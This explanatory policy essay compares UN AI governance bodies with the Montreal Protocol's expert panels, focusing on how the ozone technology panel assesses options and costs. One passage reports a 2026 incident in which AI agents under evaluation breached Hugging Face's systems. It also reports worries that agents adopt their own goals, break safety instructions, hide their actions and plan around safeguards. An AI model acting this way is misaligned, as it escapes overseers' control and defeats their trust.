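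Ressa also described the Panel's job as giving "the evidence and the options". When another reporter asked about urgency, she mentioned independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, national AI safety institutes, technical staff on loan to regulators, and incident reporting. All of these appear in the report. They are options in the everyday sense, but nobody has estimated their effects or costs.

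An AFP reporter compared the Panel with the IPCC and suggested that describing the science of climate change for decades had not been enough. Bengio replied that truth and preferences are different kinds of thing, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example, and said that people who had seen it had advised the Panel to keep science and policy cleanly separate.

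Bengio's argument is a good reason for scientists not to negotiate their wording with governments or recommend laws. It is a much weaker reason not to estimate what a safeguard does and costs, since such estimates fall mostly on the truth side of the line he draws.

### What followed the launch

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its programme, reproduced in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), allotted one hour to the Panel's report, followed by three hours of plenary sessions for ministers and other participants, and then thematic discussions. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Recurring themes in the summary were the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, human rights, the protection of children, and cooperation.

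Ressa had told reporters that the prescribing would happen in Geneva, but the General Assembly created the Dialogue only to discuss cooperation and share best practices. It meets for at most two days a year, and its two co-chairs then write a summary. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* recounts that the 2026 co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later said work was still needed to turn the meeting's momentum into institutional follow-through. The Assembly asked the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to go a little further and seek common understandings among governments on which areas deserve priority.

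The division of labour therefore leaves the remedies without a proper comparison. The Panel does not make one when it gives governments its evidence. The governments then meet briefly, and by the Panel's own account most lack the expertise to examine the most capable models, let alone compare ways of making them safer.

On 21 September 2026 the UN AI Panel released its first thematic brief, about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. The Panel drew the immediate lesson that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but its deeper worry was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

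The brief discusses remedies as well as the incident. It reviews practices from other high-risk fields, and Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, named incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards as lessons from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. Lu added that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". Few would disagree, but a regulator who could fund only one of these practices would not learn which to choose.

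The Panel also left open whether safeguards designed today will still work once AI agents can understand them and plan around them, a problem that aircraft safety checks do not face. An estimate of how well an AI safeguard works could therefore become outdated as AI systems change, even if the original test was sound.

One of the briefs planned in the preliminary report would cover governance instruments and the evaluation of their effectiveness. This is the closest either body's plans come to an options assessment, and it could add to the thin evidence. The Panel did not mention the instruments' costs.

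### What neither body supplies

Governments can learn a good deal from both assessments about the risks of AI and the safeguards that exist. Neither one gives them:

- the cost of each safeguard in money, delay and lost usefulness, with an account of who would pay;
- a comparison of several safeguards against the same risk, using the same measures of success;
- a systematic estimate of how much harm each safeguard would prevent in ordinary use, outside a test;
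- a judgement of whether a particular safeguard is feasible for a country with few specialists and little computing power;
- a regular check on whether the measures that governments have adopted did what they expected, and at the price they expected.

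## How the ozone treaty divided the work among three panels

Governments that belong to the ozone treaty regularly receive much of what the two AI assessments leave out. Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the Parties to review the treaty's controls every four years, starting in 1990, based on "available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information". At least a year before each review, the Parties must convene panels of experts in those fields, choose their members and decide what they should report on. The panels then have a year to deliver their conclusions.

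Under this article, governments do the assessing and experts supply the information. The experts' work is also tied to a date by which governments must review their own rules. The UN AI Panel reports every year, but no treaty requires anyone to reconsider a rule in response.

As the treaty has grown, the duty in Article 6 has expanded from one article of controls to eleven in the current text (Ozone Secretariat, *Article 6*).

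### From four panels to three

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) started the process in 1988, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Assessment Panels* (2004). At their first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989, the Parties endorsed four panels, one for each kind of information that Article 6 mentions.

Under the panels' instructions, printed in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI*, the atmospheric scientists were to write four chapters of 50 to 100 pages, plus a ten-page summary that policymakers could follow. The technical experts were to "explore all options" for phasing out the chemicals. The economists were to define and evaluate a set of "policy scenarios," with chapters on the costs and the benefits of using fewer CFCs.

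The panels were not supposed to write recommendations. Their four reports went to a working group of governments ten months before the Parties' second meeting, and that group combined them and drafted the recommendations.

Shortly after the 1990 London meeting, the Parties merged the technical and economic panels into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (the technology panel). The two panels' subjects had overlapped from the start, because the economic panel was instructed to cover the economics of the new technology as well as the damage from a thinner ozone layer.

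The Parties later narrowed the job. In 1989 the economists were supposed to compare policies, but under its current terms of reference, which date from 2012, the technology panel "does not evaluate policy issues".

### Who does what, and for whom

UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology* (1999) counts everyone who worked on the three main reports of 1998.

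| Panel | Experts | Countries | Length of main report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science panel | 304 | 35 | about 750 pages |
| Effects panel | 102 | 31 | about 200 pages |
| Technology panel | 230 | 46 | about 300 pages |

The science panel reports on the state of the ozone layer and on related atmospheric questions, such as how ozone and climate affect each other. It is run by four co-chairs, who currently come from a British university, a Rwandan university and two US agencies, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The co-chairs choose the topics and authors, outside scientists review the drafts, and then authors and reviewers meet for a week to agree on the conclusions and finish the executive summary. The meeting for the 2026 assessment took place in Geneva in July. The summary is out, and the full report is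 due at the end of December.

Scientists settle the wording of that summary, without the government approval that the IPCC's summaries need.

The effects panel assesses how a thinner ozone layer affects people, crops, sea life and materials. In 1998 it had 25 members, mostly university researchers who study how light affects living things and chemicals. In the early 1990s it found that a lasting 10% loss of ozone would be associated with a 26% rise in non-melanoma skin cancer. Such an estimate is much more meaningful to a health minister than a measurement of chlorine.

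Besides evaluating substitutes, the technology panel reports on how much of each controlled chemical people still make and use. It has around 20 members, including the co-chairs of its options committees. The five committees now cover foams, fire suppression, the fumigant methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration together with air conditioning and heat pumps. Each has about 20 members of its own from industry, government and universities. Including people from industry raises obvious questions about conflicts of interest.

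The technology panel works almost continuously, while the other two work mainly on a four-year cycle. It writes a progress report every year, reviews requests for exemptions, and every three years estimates how much money developing countries will need to comply. In 2023 its reports ran to seven volumes. By 1999 UNEP was calling it a "standing advisory group".

All three panels report to the Parties through the Ozone Secretariat, the UNEP office that serves the treaty. The technology panel's progress report normally arrives in May or June. Delegates discuss it in June or July at a working group open to every Party, and they can give the experts further questions to work on. The annual Meeting of the Parties makes the decisions towards the end of the year. Every four years the Parties also give all three panels a list of topics to cover, and the panels' co-chairs write a joint synthesis the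 year after the main reports. Governments therefore have a lot of control over what the panels study but very little over what they conclude.

### Where the technology panel has to stop

The technology panel "does not recommend policy" or judge national plans, according to the terms of reference reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*. So the experts can report that a substitute refrigerant is on sale at a certain price and works in hot climates, but they can't tell the Parties to bring a phase-out date forward or call a country's phase-out plan bad.

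The ban on judging national plans makes it easier for governments to accept the panel, but it would also prevent an AI panel working under the same terms from checking whether a national law had the effect the government expected.

The Parties fairly often ask the panel for technical recommendations. For example, it advises on which methods of destroying waste chemicals work well enough for the Parties to approve. In November 2026 the Parties added steam plasma arc to their list of approved methods. In these cases the Parties have usually agreed on criteria beforehand, so the experts judge whether a particular technology or use meets them.

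Outside those cases, the experts use a stock phrase, "Parties may wish to consider", and a version of it appears in their instructions. When a government reports a new chemical that might deplete ozone, the science panel estimates how destructive it is and passes the estimate to the technology panel. The technology panel then reports how widely people use the chemical, what could replace it, and what actions "the Parties might wish to consider".

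In an invented example, the panel writes that Parties may wish to consider ending an exemption for some laboratory solvent. This is to some extent a polite recommendation, since delegates can tell which way the experts lean, especially if they mention only one action. But the panel doesn't claim that the Parties ought to act, and it gives them something specific to discuss. Any government can turn the idea into a formal proposal, or everyone can drop it without openly rejecting expert advice. Like the IPCC's conditional statements, the phrase is most honest when several actions follow it.

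Governments sometimes set aside a panel's estimate. In 2026 the technology panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029 from the Multilateral Fund, which helps them comply with the treaty, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November the Parties settled on $695 million, less than 60% of the panel's lower figure, and nearly half of that was left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat described the sum as adequate. It is not the panel's place to object, since how much to pay is a policy decision.

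### The science panel studies remedies too

The science panel studies the problem, but like the technology panel it also works on solutions. It spends a good deal of effort calculating what would happen to the ozone layer if governments tightened the rules.

The calculation combines the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere into a single number, usually called equivalent chlorine. Bromine gets extra weight because it destroys ozone much faster. Let C(t) be the equivalent chlorine in year t if the rules stay as they are. The scientists then assume one change, such as an end to all production of some chemical next year, and work out a new path, C*(t). Adding up C(t) − C*(t) over all the years gives the area between the two curves, which roughly measures the harm the change would prevent, because skin cancer and many other effects depend on long-term exposure. The scientists can also report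 how many years sooner equivalent chlorine would fall back to its 1980 level.

UNEP's synthesis applies the same method to the treaty itself. Under the 1990 amendments, chlorine would have grown much more slowly over the following decades but could still have started rising rapidly again later. The 1992 amendments were the first under which chlorine was projected to peak. A delegate looking at these curves in 1991 could see, without any recommendation from the scientists, that the existing treaty would not solve the problem.

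One chapter of the science panel's 2010 assessment was titled *A Focus on Information and Options for Policymakers*. The 2026 assessment covers stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This is a policy option, and the science panel is evaluating how it would affect the ozone layer.

The science panel can't determine whether producers could stop making a chemical next year. Stopping might leave hospitals without inhalers, for example. The panels are therefore divided by expertise. Atmospheric scientists estimate what a measure would achieve, while engineers and economists estimate whether it is feasible and what it would cost. Governments need both estimates for the same measure. In the 1999 synthesis, the co-chairs selected several possible further controls and reported the atmospheric response to each alongside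 its technical and economic feasibility.

The arrangement worked well in 1991 and 1992. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision III/12*, the Parties asked the panels, and the technology panel in particular, to evaluate an earlier phase-out, for example by 1997, and its effects on developing countries. The technology panel found enough substitutes across all sectors for a virtual phase-out of CFCs by some point between 1995 and 1997. The science panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning outside the tropics in spring and summer as well as in winter. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the Parties moved the phase-out dates earlier, and developed countries agreed to end CFC production by 1996.

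Here governments named the option, experts evaluated it, and governments then decided. The panels deserve only part of the credit for the phase-out, because many multinational companies were already giving up the chemicals much faster than the treaty required. The technology panel was partly describing a change that had begun without it.

### HFCs, a remedy with a side effect

In the early 1990s manufacturers began to replace the CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). The ozone treaty treated HFCs as part of the solution because they contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone themselves. But they are strong greenhouse gases, and many trap hundreds or thousands of times more heat than the same mass of carbon dioxide.

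In 1992 the Parties asked the technology panel to assess the "direct and indirect global-warming effects" of the alternatives, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/13*. The direct effect comes from gas that leaks out of the equipment, and the indirect effect comes from power stations that burn fuel to run it. A refrigerator filled with a harmless gas can therefore cause more warming than one filled with an HFC if it uses much more electricity.

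By 2002 the Kyoto Protocol listed HFCs among the gases that rich countries should cut, while the ozone treaty was pushing companies to use them. Governments under both treaties asked for a joint assessment, and in 2005 the IPCC and the technology panel published *Safeguarding the Ozone Layer and the Global Climate System*. Delegates approved its summary line by line, as they do for other IPCC reports.

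The joint report covered CFCs, HFCs and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which deplete ozone less than CFCs and which the treaty had allowed as a stopgap. Annual emissions of these gases had the warming effect of about 7.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide around 1990 and about 2.5 billion by 2000, so the ozone treaty had done a lot for the climate, largely by accident. The report estimated that better containment, recovery of old gas and different substitutes could roughly halve the remaining emissions expected in 2015, but it didn't recommend these measures to either set of governments.

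Some of the experts also published together under their own names. In 2007 Stephen Andersen, then a co-chair of the technology panel, and David Fahey, now a co-chair of the science panel, published a paper with three colleagues estimating that the treaty had delayed warming by 7 to 12 years. The estimate is quoted in IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a fact sheet from an institute that campaigns for faster cuts. Papers like this one let people from different panels combine their knowledge without waiting for the Parties to ask.

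Even so, the Parties took eleven years after the joint report to reach a decision. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controls on HFCs in 2009. India, China and others objected, partly because they thought gases that don't harm ozone belonged under the climate convention. By 2016 the Parties had four rival proposals, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016) laid out article by article. That October, in Kigali, they agreed to cut HFCs by 80% to 85% by the late 2040s. The text published by the UK government (2024) sets the limits in carbon dioxide equivalents, so a tonne of a strongly warming HFC uses up more of a country's allowance than a tonne of a weak one.

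The early results are good. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports the science panel's 2022 estimate that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5 degrees of warming by 2100. The estimate depends on how fast HFC use would have grown without the amendment, which nobody can observe.

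I don't think the split between panels explains the long delay.

The evidence was available by 2005, and later arguments were about which treaty had authority over HFCs and who would pay. But the case shows a weakness in how the Parties framed the work. A panel that looks for substitutes within the subject of one treaty can easily overlook harm outside it, and here governments had to make a specific request to widen the question. The same could happen with AI safeguards if experts had to report only on how well each one prevents misuse.

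### CFC-11, a gas that should have been disappearing

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, a NOAA chemist, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that somebody was releasing a lot of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, even though countries had declared almost no production since 2006.

The team estimated emissions without relying on those reports. Let M be the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere and E the amount people emit in a year. Sunlight destroys roughly a fiftieth of M each year, so the yearly change in M is E − M/50. Stations around the world measure M, so scientists can solve for E. After 2012 M was still falling, but only about half as fast as before. Emissions must therefore have risen, by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%.

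Air samples could show that CFC-11 emissions had gone up but not why. Old buildings and refrigeration equipment still contain the chemical and might have been leaking it faster, or someone might have been making more.

In November 2018 the Parties asked the science panel for a fuller account of the CFC-11 emissions and the technology panel for possible sources. In 2019 a technology panel task force reviewed those sources, including leaks from old equipment and the various ways of making and using the gas. It concluded that old equipment was unlikely to explain the rise and that the most likely cause was new production for insulating foam. Much of the gas stays trapped in the foam and seeps out over decades, so factories must have made considerably more CFC-11 than had reached the air.

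People outside the panels identified who was responsible. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in July 2018 that foam companies in China had admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase in emissions to eastern China. The Chinese authorities stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the rise.

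This is the best argument for keeping the panels separate. Much of the technology panel's production data comes from countries' own reports, and a country with illegal factories doesn't report their output. The atmospheric scientists' measurements provided an independent check. A single panel would have had the same measurements, but it might have been tempted to reconcile them with the reported production before publishing either. Because the panels worked separately, the mismatch became public and the Parties had to respond to it.

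Measurements have also cast doubt on one of the treaty's assumptions. The Parties exempted chemicals that factories use up as feedstock, meaning ingredients for other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces this exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% of the feedstock produced would escape. The science panel's 2022 assessment found that feedstock emissions were larger than expected. Montzka co-wrote the 2026 paper, as did Lambert Kuijpers, who co-edited the 1999 synthesis and co-chaired the technology panel for many years.

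But finding a mismatch doesn't guarantee that governments will fix it. The current one involves HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Measurements show more of it in the air than countries' reports can account for. The Parties adopted decisions on HFC-23 every year from 2022 to 2025, and the technology panel reported on it in each of the three years after the first decision. In November 2026 both panels updated the Parties on the gap. The Parties responded by encouraging countries to share emissions data voluntarily and asking the science panel for more analysis.

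At the same meeting they discussed building more monitoring stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on terms for the countries that would host them. When a region has no stations, scientists can often tell that the global totals don't add up but not where the unaccounted-for gas is coming from.

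## How the technology panel evaluates options and costs

The technology panel writes almost everything in response to requests from governments. The Ozone Secretariat keeps a table of these requests, with 23 entries for 2026. The oldest, from 1992, led to the panel's annual progress report. Some requests are conditional. For instance, the panel revisits one industrial solvent only if it finds compelling new information.

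### A request from start to finish

Aircraft still carry halon 1301 to put out fires in engines and cargo holds. In November 2025 the Parties asked the panel to report how much was left and where, and asked the Ozone Secretariat to put its experts in touch with the UN's civil aviation agency. They wanted the report before their working group met the following July.

The job went to the options committee on fire suppression. When a question fits none of the five committees, the panel can set up a temporary task force of panel members, committee members and outside experts. The task force normally has a year to finish.

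Committees and task forces admit no observers and show drafts only to people they choose, though anyone can send them information. Under the terms of reference reproduced by UNEP, the members write their report by consensus but "must reflect any minority views appropriately", so members who can't resolve a disagreement still have to agree on how to describe it.

The full panel then reviews the report but must forward it "without modification", apart from editorial or factual corrections that the committee's co-chairs have accepted. The panel may attach its own comments, so governments can read both opinions if it thinks its specialists are wrong. The drawback is that the panel can't rewrite a weak report before sending it on. Members of the public can comment on the final version, and the co-chairs have to reply.

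The halon committee estimated that supplies would run out around 2035, give or take four years, but aircraft designs now in production will need the gas for at least another 50 years. In Bangkok in July 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), the United States, Cameroon and the European Union asked why a map in the committee's report covered only Europe. The committee explained that the map was an example drawn from the data it had. Australia and Canada said the run-out date worried them. The Parties then closed the item but left open a return to it in 2027.

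The panel gave a competent answer to a precise question, but the Parties have so far made no decision. They are not obliged to act on a report, and the panel has no way to press them.

More than 150 volunteers do this work, and they told delegates in Bangkok that the workload was growing while funding for in-person meetings was hard to find. In November the Parties agreed to let the foam and methyl bromide committees report every two years unless governments need something sooner, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

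### What "feasible" means

Governments usually want to know whether an alternative is "technically and economically feasible", a phrase that also appears in their rules for exempting particular uses from a ban. The terms of reference contain no formula for deciding this, so the experts have to use judgement. Roughly speaking, an alternative is technically feasible if it does the job under the conditions in which people will use it, and economically feasible if they can afford it.

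Those conditions can matter a great deal for products such as asthma inhalers. The common pressurised kind uses an HFC to push out the medicine, and patients take more than 43 billion doses a year from these inhalers. In 2024 the Parties asked the panel about the availability, technical feasibility, economic viability, safety and market penetration of propellants that cause less warming. The panel gave an interim answer in its annual progress report (TEAP, 2026).

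Dry powder inhalers, which need no propellant, have been on the market for years, but factories take much longer to fill them, and replacing pressurised inhalers with them would require a lot of capital and time. Two new propellants in development also work, and the first inhaler to use one of them has gone on sale in the UK. But the new propellants are more flammable, so manufacturers have to design and pay for suitable plants.

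Meanwhile, the old propellant is becoming harder to supply. Chemical plants make the raw HFC in a continuous process that they typically can't run below about 60% of capacity. As makers of other products stop using the gas, plants merge or close, and one British company already purifies almost all the medical-grade propellant for developed countries. The panel expects costs to rise but thinks supplies will probably last into the early 2030s. Patients in poorer countries are most at risk, because even a small price increase can make an inhaler unaffordable.

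The assessment had to find out who supplies whom, at what scale and at what price, and the answers differ between London and Lagos. This was harder than showing that the new propellants work, which an engineer could have done without that information.

A chemical called 2-BTP can replace halon in some aircraft fire extinguishers, and European regulators have approved it. But some governments define PFAS, the group of persistent substances often called "forever chemicals", broadly enough to include it. Manufacturers will not commit to 2-BTP unless they are confident they can still use it in 12 to 25 years. The possibility of a future ban can therefore make a substitute infeasible even if it works well.

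The panel told delegates that governments should align their PFAS rules more closely. When the European Union questioned its approach, the panel replied that it is always "policy neutral". This is hard to accept, since telling governments to align their rules is a policy recommendation by any ordinary definition. The refrigeration committee was more careful. When asked how to weigh a refrigerant's safety against its price and climate effect, it left that to equipment manufacturers and made no recommendation.

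### Weighted tonnes and cost per kilogram

To compare chemicals, the panel and the Parties need a common unit. A kilogram of one gas can destroy twenty times as much ozone as a kilogram of another, so a plain total of tonnes is not much use. Each chemical therefore has an ozone depletion potential (ODP), which is the ozone that a kilogram of it destroys relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. Multiplying each tonnage by its ODP and adding up the results gives ODP-weighted tonnes:

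weighted total = (tonnes of A × ODP of A) + (tonnes of B × ODP of B) + …

The three chemicals below are the largest feedstocks for which TEAP gives exact tonnages, and the last column shows the weighted figure calculated for each.

| Chemical | Tonnes in 2024 | ODP | Weighted tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCFC-22 | 990,395 | 0.055 | 54,472 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 343,035 | 1.1 | 377,339 |
| HCFC-142b | 314,881 | 0.065 | 20,467 |
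| Total | 1,648,311 | | 452,278 |

HCFC-22 accounts for 60% of the tonnage but 12% of the weighted total, while carbon tetrachloride accounts for 21% of the tonnage and 83% of the weighted total. Because these chemicals are feedstocks, the figures measure the amounts factories handle, not emissions.

Cost per kilogram is the other main measure. Start with the extra cost of switching, meaning new equipment plus any increase in running costs, and divide it by the kilograms a factory no longer uses each year. Suppose, with invented costs, that two factories want to convert:

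- A foam factory uses 100 tonnes of HCFC-142b a year. Conversion costs $600,000, or $6 per kilogram.
- A solvent user gets through 20 tonnes of CFC-113 a year. Conversion costs $400,000, or $20 per kilogram.

Weighting by ozone-depleting potential (ODP) reverses the ranking and makes the solvent user a better buy than the foam factory. CFC-113 has an ODP of 0.8, so the solvent user eliminates 16 weighted tonnes, compared with 6.5 for the foam factory. The cost per weighted kilogram is $25 for the solvent user and about $92 for the foam factory.

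Cost per ODP-weighted kilogram does not work for HFCs, because their ODP is zero and the cost would be infinite. The experts weight HFCs by their warming effect instead. HFC-23 warms the climate about 119 times as much as the same mass of HFC-152a, so a fund that counted unweighted kilograms would badly undervalue projects to destroy HFC-23.

Cost per kilogram is also a misleading measure for small countries. A national training programme for refrigeration technicians might cost $200,000 whether the country uses 5 tonnes of refrigerant a year or 500. That is $40 per kilogram in the first case and 40 cents in the second. Cuba, Samoa and the Cook Islands made this kind of argument in Bangkok. The panel's estimates for the smallest users consist mainly of fixed and training costs, but its experts conceded that these costs would leave little room for anything else.

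### Canada's steam plasma torch

The panel's evaluation of a Canadian machine for destroying old refrigerants shows how the panel works when the Parties specify exactly what to measure.

Under the treaty, a country can subtract the chemicals it destroys from its production total, provided it uses a method that the Parties have approved. It may then make almost the same amount again within the same year and the same group of chemicals. If an approved machine let a tenth of the gas escape, a country could claim credit for gas that was really in the air and produce more to replace it. The Parties therefore approve methods on the basis of one number, the share of the chemical that a machine destroys:

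destruction efficiency = (mass fed in − mass leaving the chimney) ÷ mass fed in

For concentrated gas, the minimum destruction efficiency is 99.99%, so at most 100 grams can escape per tonne. For old foam and other materials that contain only a little of the gas, the minimum is 95%, which allows up to 50 kilograms to escape per tonne of gas.

Canada sent in data, some of it confidential, on a patented torch that heats steam into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. In the plasma, reactive fragments of water break the refrigerant into smaller molecules such as carbon monoxide, hydrogen chloride and hydrogen fluoride.

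Three members of the committee on medical and chemical uses reviewed the data independently. They asked Canada questions and revised their assessments based on the answers. Two more experts, one from the main panel, then reviewed the evaluations, and the committee reached consensus on a recommendation.

According to TEAP, less than 10 grams of each tonne escaped destruction in the torch, while the 99.99% threshold allows 100 grams. Emissions of dioxins, acid gases, soot and carbon monoxide were below the panel's advisory limits. The torch processed 30 to 50 kilograms an hour, above the panel's minimum of 1.

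The data covered CFC-11, CFC-12, HCFC-22 and HFC-134a. Canada's submission mentioned tests on more than 60 compounds but included no results for the rest, and the panel did not accept those results without seeing them. It recommended approval for the main group of CFCs, for HCFCs, and for all HFCs in the treaty except HFC-23. For six other groups, including halons and carbon tetrachloride, it wrote "unable to assess".

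The panel was strict about extending results from one group of chemicals to another but fairly relaxed within a group. It accepted results for two of the five main CFCs as evidence for all five, and results for one HCFC as evidence for all the others. Chemists have reasons to expect similar molecules to break up in similar ways, but that is still an inference. The gap for HFC-23 matters more in practice because it is the only gas whose destruction the treaty requires, and the torch can't yet be used to meet that requirement.

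The assessment criteria do not include cost, although the panel's name includes the word "economic". In Bangkok, Bahrain pointed out that the price of such machines could make them impractical for developing countries. The omission is defensible because approval allows countries to use the torch but doesn't require them to buy one. But a government with old refrigerant to destroy can now choose among more than a dozen approved methods, and the list doesn't show which is cheapest.

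US delegates asked whether anyone was already using the torch. The committee said the submission didn't specify, and Canada said use was limited so far. Delegates could not see the confidential data and had to trust the reviewers, but nobody objected, and the Parties gave their approval in November.

### Forecasts for CFCs

Forecasting how fast a whole industry can change is much harder than testing a machine. The technology panel's good reputation comes in large part from its early forecasts for CFCs.

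In 1989 the technical experts judged that, with existing technology, countries could cut the five CFCs then controlled by at least 95% by 2000. At the time, the treaty required developed countries only to halve them by the end of the 1990s. In London in 1990 the Parties went slightly further than the experts' figure and agreed that developed countries would end CFC production by 2000, with ten more years for developing countries.

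In the 1991 assessment, the experts estimated that industry could manage without CFCs three to five years earlier than they had thought in 1989. The Parties later moved the phase-out date to 1996. By the 1994 assessment, developed countries had little more than a year left before the phase-out, and attention had turned to the last few uses without good substitutes. Inhalers were the best known, and that year the Parties also exempted laboratory uses.

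The first forecast proved too cautious. Faster progress didn't contradict it, because "at least 95%" is a minimum. But a government that read 2000 as the earliest realistic date would have planned for a slower transition than the one that happened.

One reason for the caution is that experts can vouch only for substitutes they already know about. In the late 1980s, electronics companies used the solvent CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. Many of them learned to solder in a way that made cleaning unnecessary, instead of switching to another solvent, the obvious substitute.

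Another reason is that the forecast changed what companies did. Edward Parson, whose *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) is the main scholarly history of the treaty, argues that the assessments made larger cuts feasible, because they brought engineers from rival companies together to work on the same problems. When the panel published a finding that industry could manage without CFCs, suppliers also learned that the market was closing. These effects are good for the ozone layer but make the panel's accuracy hard to judge, because nobody can observe how fast industry would have moved without the forecast.

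Costs were also lower than expected, although the evidence is thinner. In a 1997 paper for the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, the economist Hart Hodges compared successive estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency. In 1988 the agency estimated that halving CFC production over ten years would cost $3.55 per kilogram. In 1993 it estimated that ending production by 1996 would cost $2.45 per kilogram, 31% less for a much stricter target.

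Neither figure came from the technology panel, and the later one is an estimate made before the phase-out was complete. A full account of actual costs would need to separate the cost of giving up CFCs from what companies would have spent on new equipment anyway. The comparison suggests that an early estimate based on known substitutes is likely to be too high if industry has time and a reason to look for new ones.

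### How much money developing countries need

The panel's most contested estimates are for the Multilateral Fund. Developed countries pay into the Fund to cover the extra costs of complying with the treaty. Since 1991 it has approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026).

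For 2027 to 2029 a task force of 18 people did the work. In simplified form, its calculation went like this:

1. For each country, work out how many kilograms of HCFCs and HFCs it has to give up to meet the treaty's next limits.
2. Multiply the kilograms by a cost per kilogram for each industry, such as foam or refrigeration.
3. For manufacturing, deduct 15%, because the Fund doesn't pay for factories that belong to foreign companies.
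4. Add costs that don't depend on kilograms, such as national ozone offices and the UN agencies that run the projects.
5. Divide the total among the coming three-year periods.

In May 2026 the task force arrived at a range of $1,282 million to $1,755 million. More than half of the $473 million gap, about $268 million, comes from the timing of spending rather than uncertainty about costs. The task force offered two schedules for HFC spending. Both add up to roughly $2.3 billion to $2.5 billion over nine years, but one spends more at the start.

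Another $122 million of the gap depends on the cost per kilogram of phasing out HCFCs. The official guidelines set a figure for each industry that is higher than the average of past projects. Using the past averages lowers the estimated cost for HCFC users from $549 million to $428 million. The remaining $83 million depends on how many of the factories that use HFCs are small businesses, which the Fund pays at a higher rate.

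Donors and recipients disagreed in Bangkok about the estimate. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States called for more realistic figures, and the US delegation complained that the panel was "costing out scenarios that are maximalist". China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted the Fund to match the needs the panel had identified.

Much of the dispute was about the starting point. The treaty measures each country's cuts from a baseline, which may be well above what the country uses now. Suppose a country has a baseline of 1,000 tonnes and must cut by 10%, but already uses only 700. A cost estimate that starts from the baseline includes money to eliminate 100 tonnes, while one that starts from current use includes none, because the country is already below its 900-tonne limit. The panel replied that its terms of reference required it to use the baseline. Several governments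 opposed a switch to current use. Their objection was reasonable, since demand for cooling is growing and a country using 700 tonnes today could pass 900 without help.

The panel also admitted that it had been optimistic in assuming that all 19 developing countries still outside the agreement on HFCs would join by 2029. If fewer joined, the estimate would be too high. Other choices made the estimate too low, including leaving out the cost of project management units and applying the 15% deduction. The task force calculated that reversing both could raise the total by around 15%.

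Delegates spent the week drafting instructions for a second report. The Ozone Secretariat's *Suggestions for additional analysis in a supplementary report on the MLF replenishment* lists their requests, including three versions of the cost per kilogram, all based on past experience. The panel's revised range, which the Parties had before them in November, was only about 4% lower at each end, but by then everyone knew which assumptions produced it.

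The sums that governments agreed are much further apart than the panel's two estimates:

| Period | New contributions | Carried over, with interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | $475 million | $65 million | $540 million |
| 2024–2026 | $526 million | $439 million | $965 million |
| 2027–2029 | $360 million | $335 million | $695 million |

The pandemic delayed the first of these agreements until July 2022, halfway through the period it was meant to fund, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* (2022). The second was the largest in the Fund's history, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023). The Parties settled the third in Kigali at an amount far below the panel's range, and new contributions fell by almost a third.

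The unspent money explains much of the cut. The $335 million carried over equals more than a third of the previous budget, and Australia and the United States had argued that the last agreement far exceeded what developing countries needed. But money can also go unspent because projects start late. Most national plans for HFCs are at an early stage, so the leftover is weak evidence that countries can do without it. In EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026), a report on the Kigali meeting, Angélica Suárez wrote that many delegates thought the approved sum did not reflect real needs.

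The coming limits will partly test the panel's estimate. Most developing countries have to cut HFCs by 10% from their baselines by January 2029, and all of them have to cut HCFCs by 97.5% by January 2030. If they meet these limits with $695 million, the donors will have good reason to call the estimate too high. If many of them miss the limits, the estimate will look more credible, but by then the shortfall will have been added to the funding needed for the next period.

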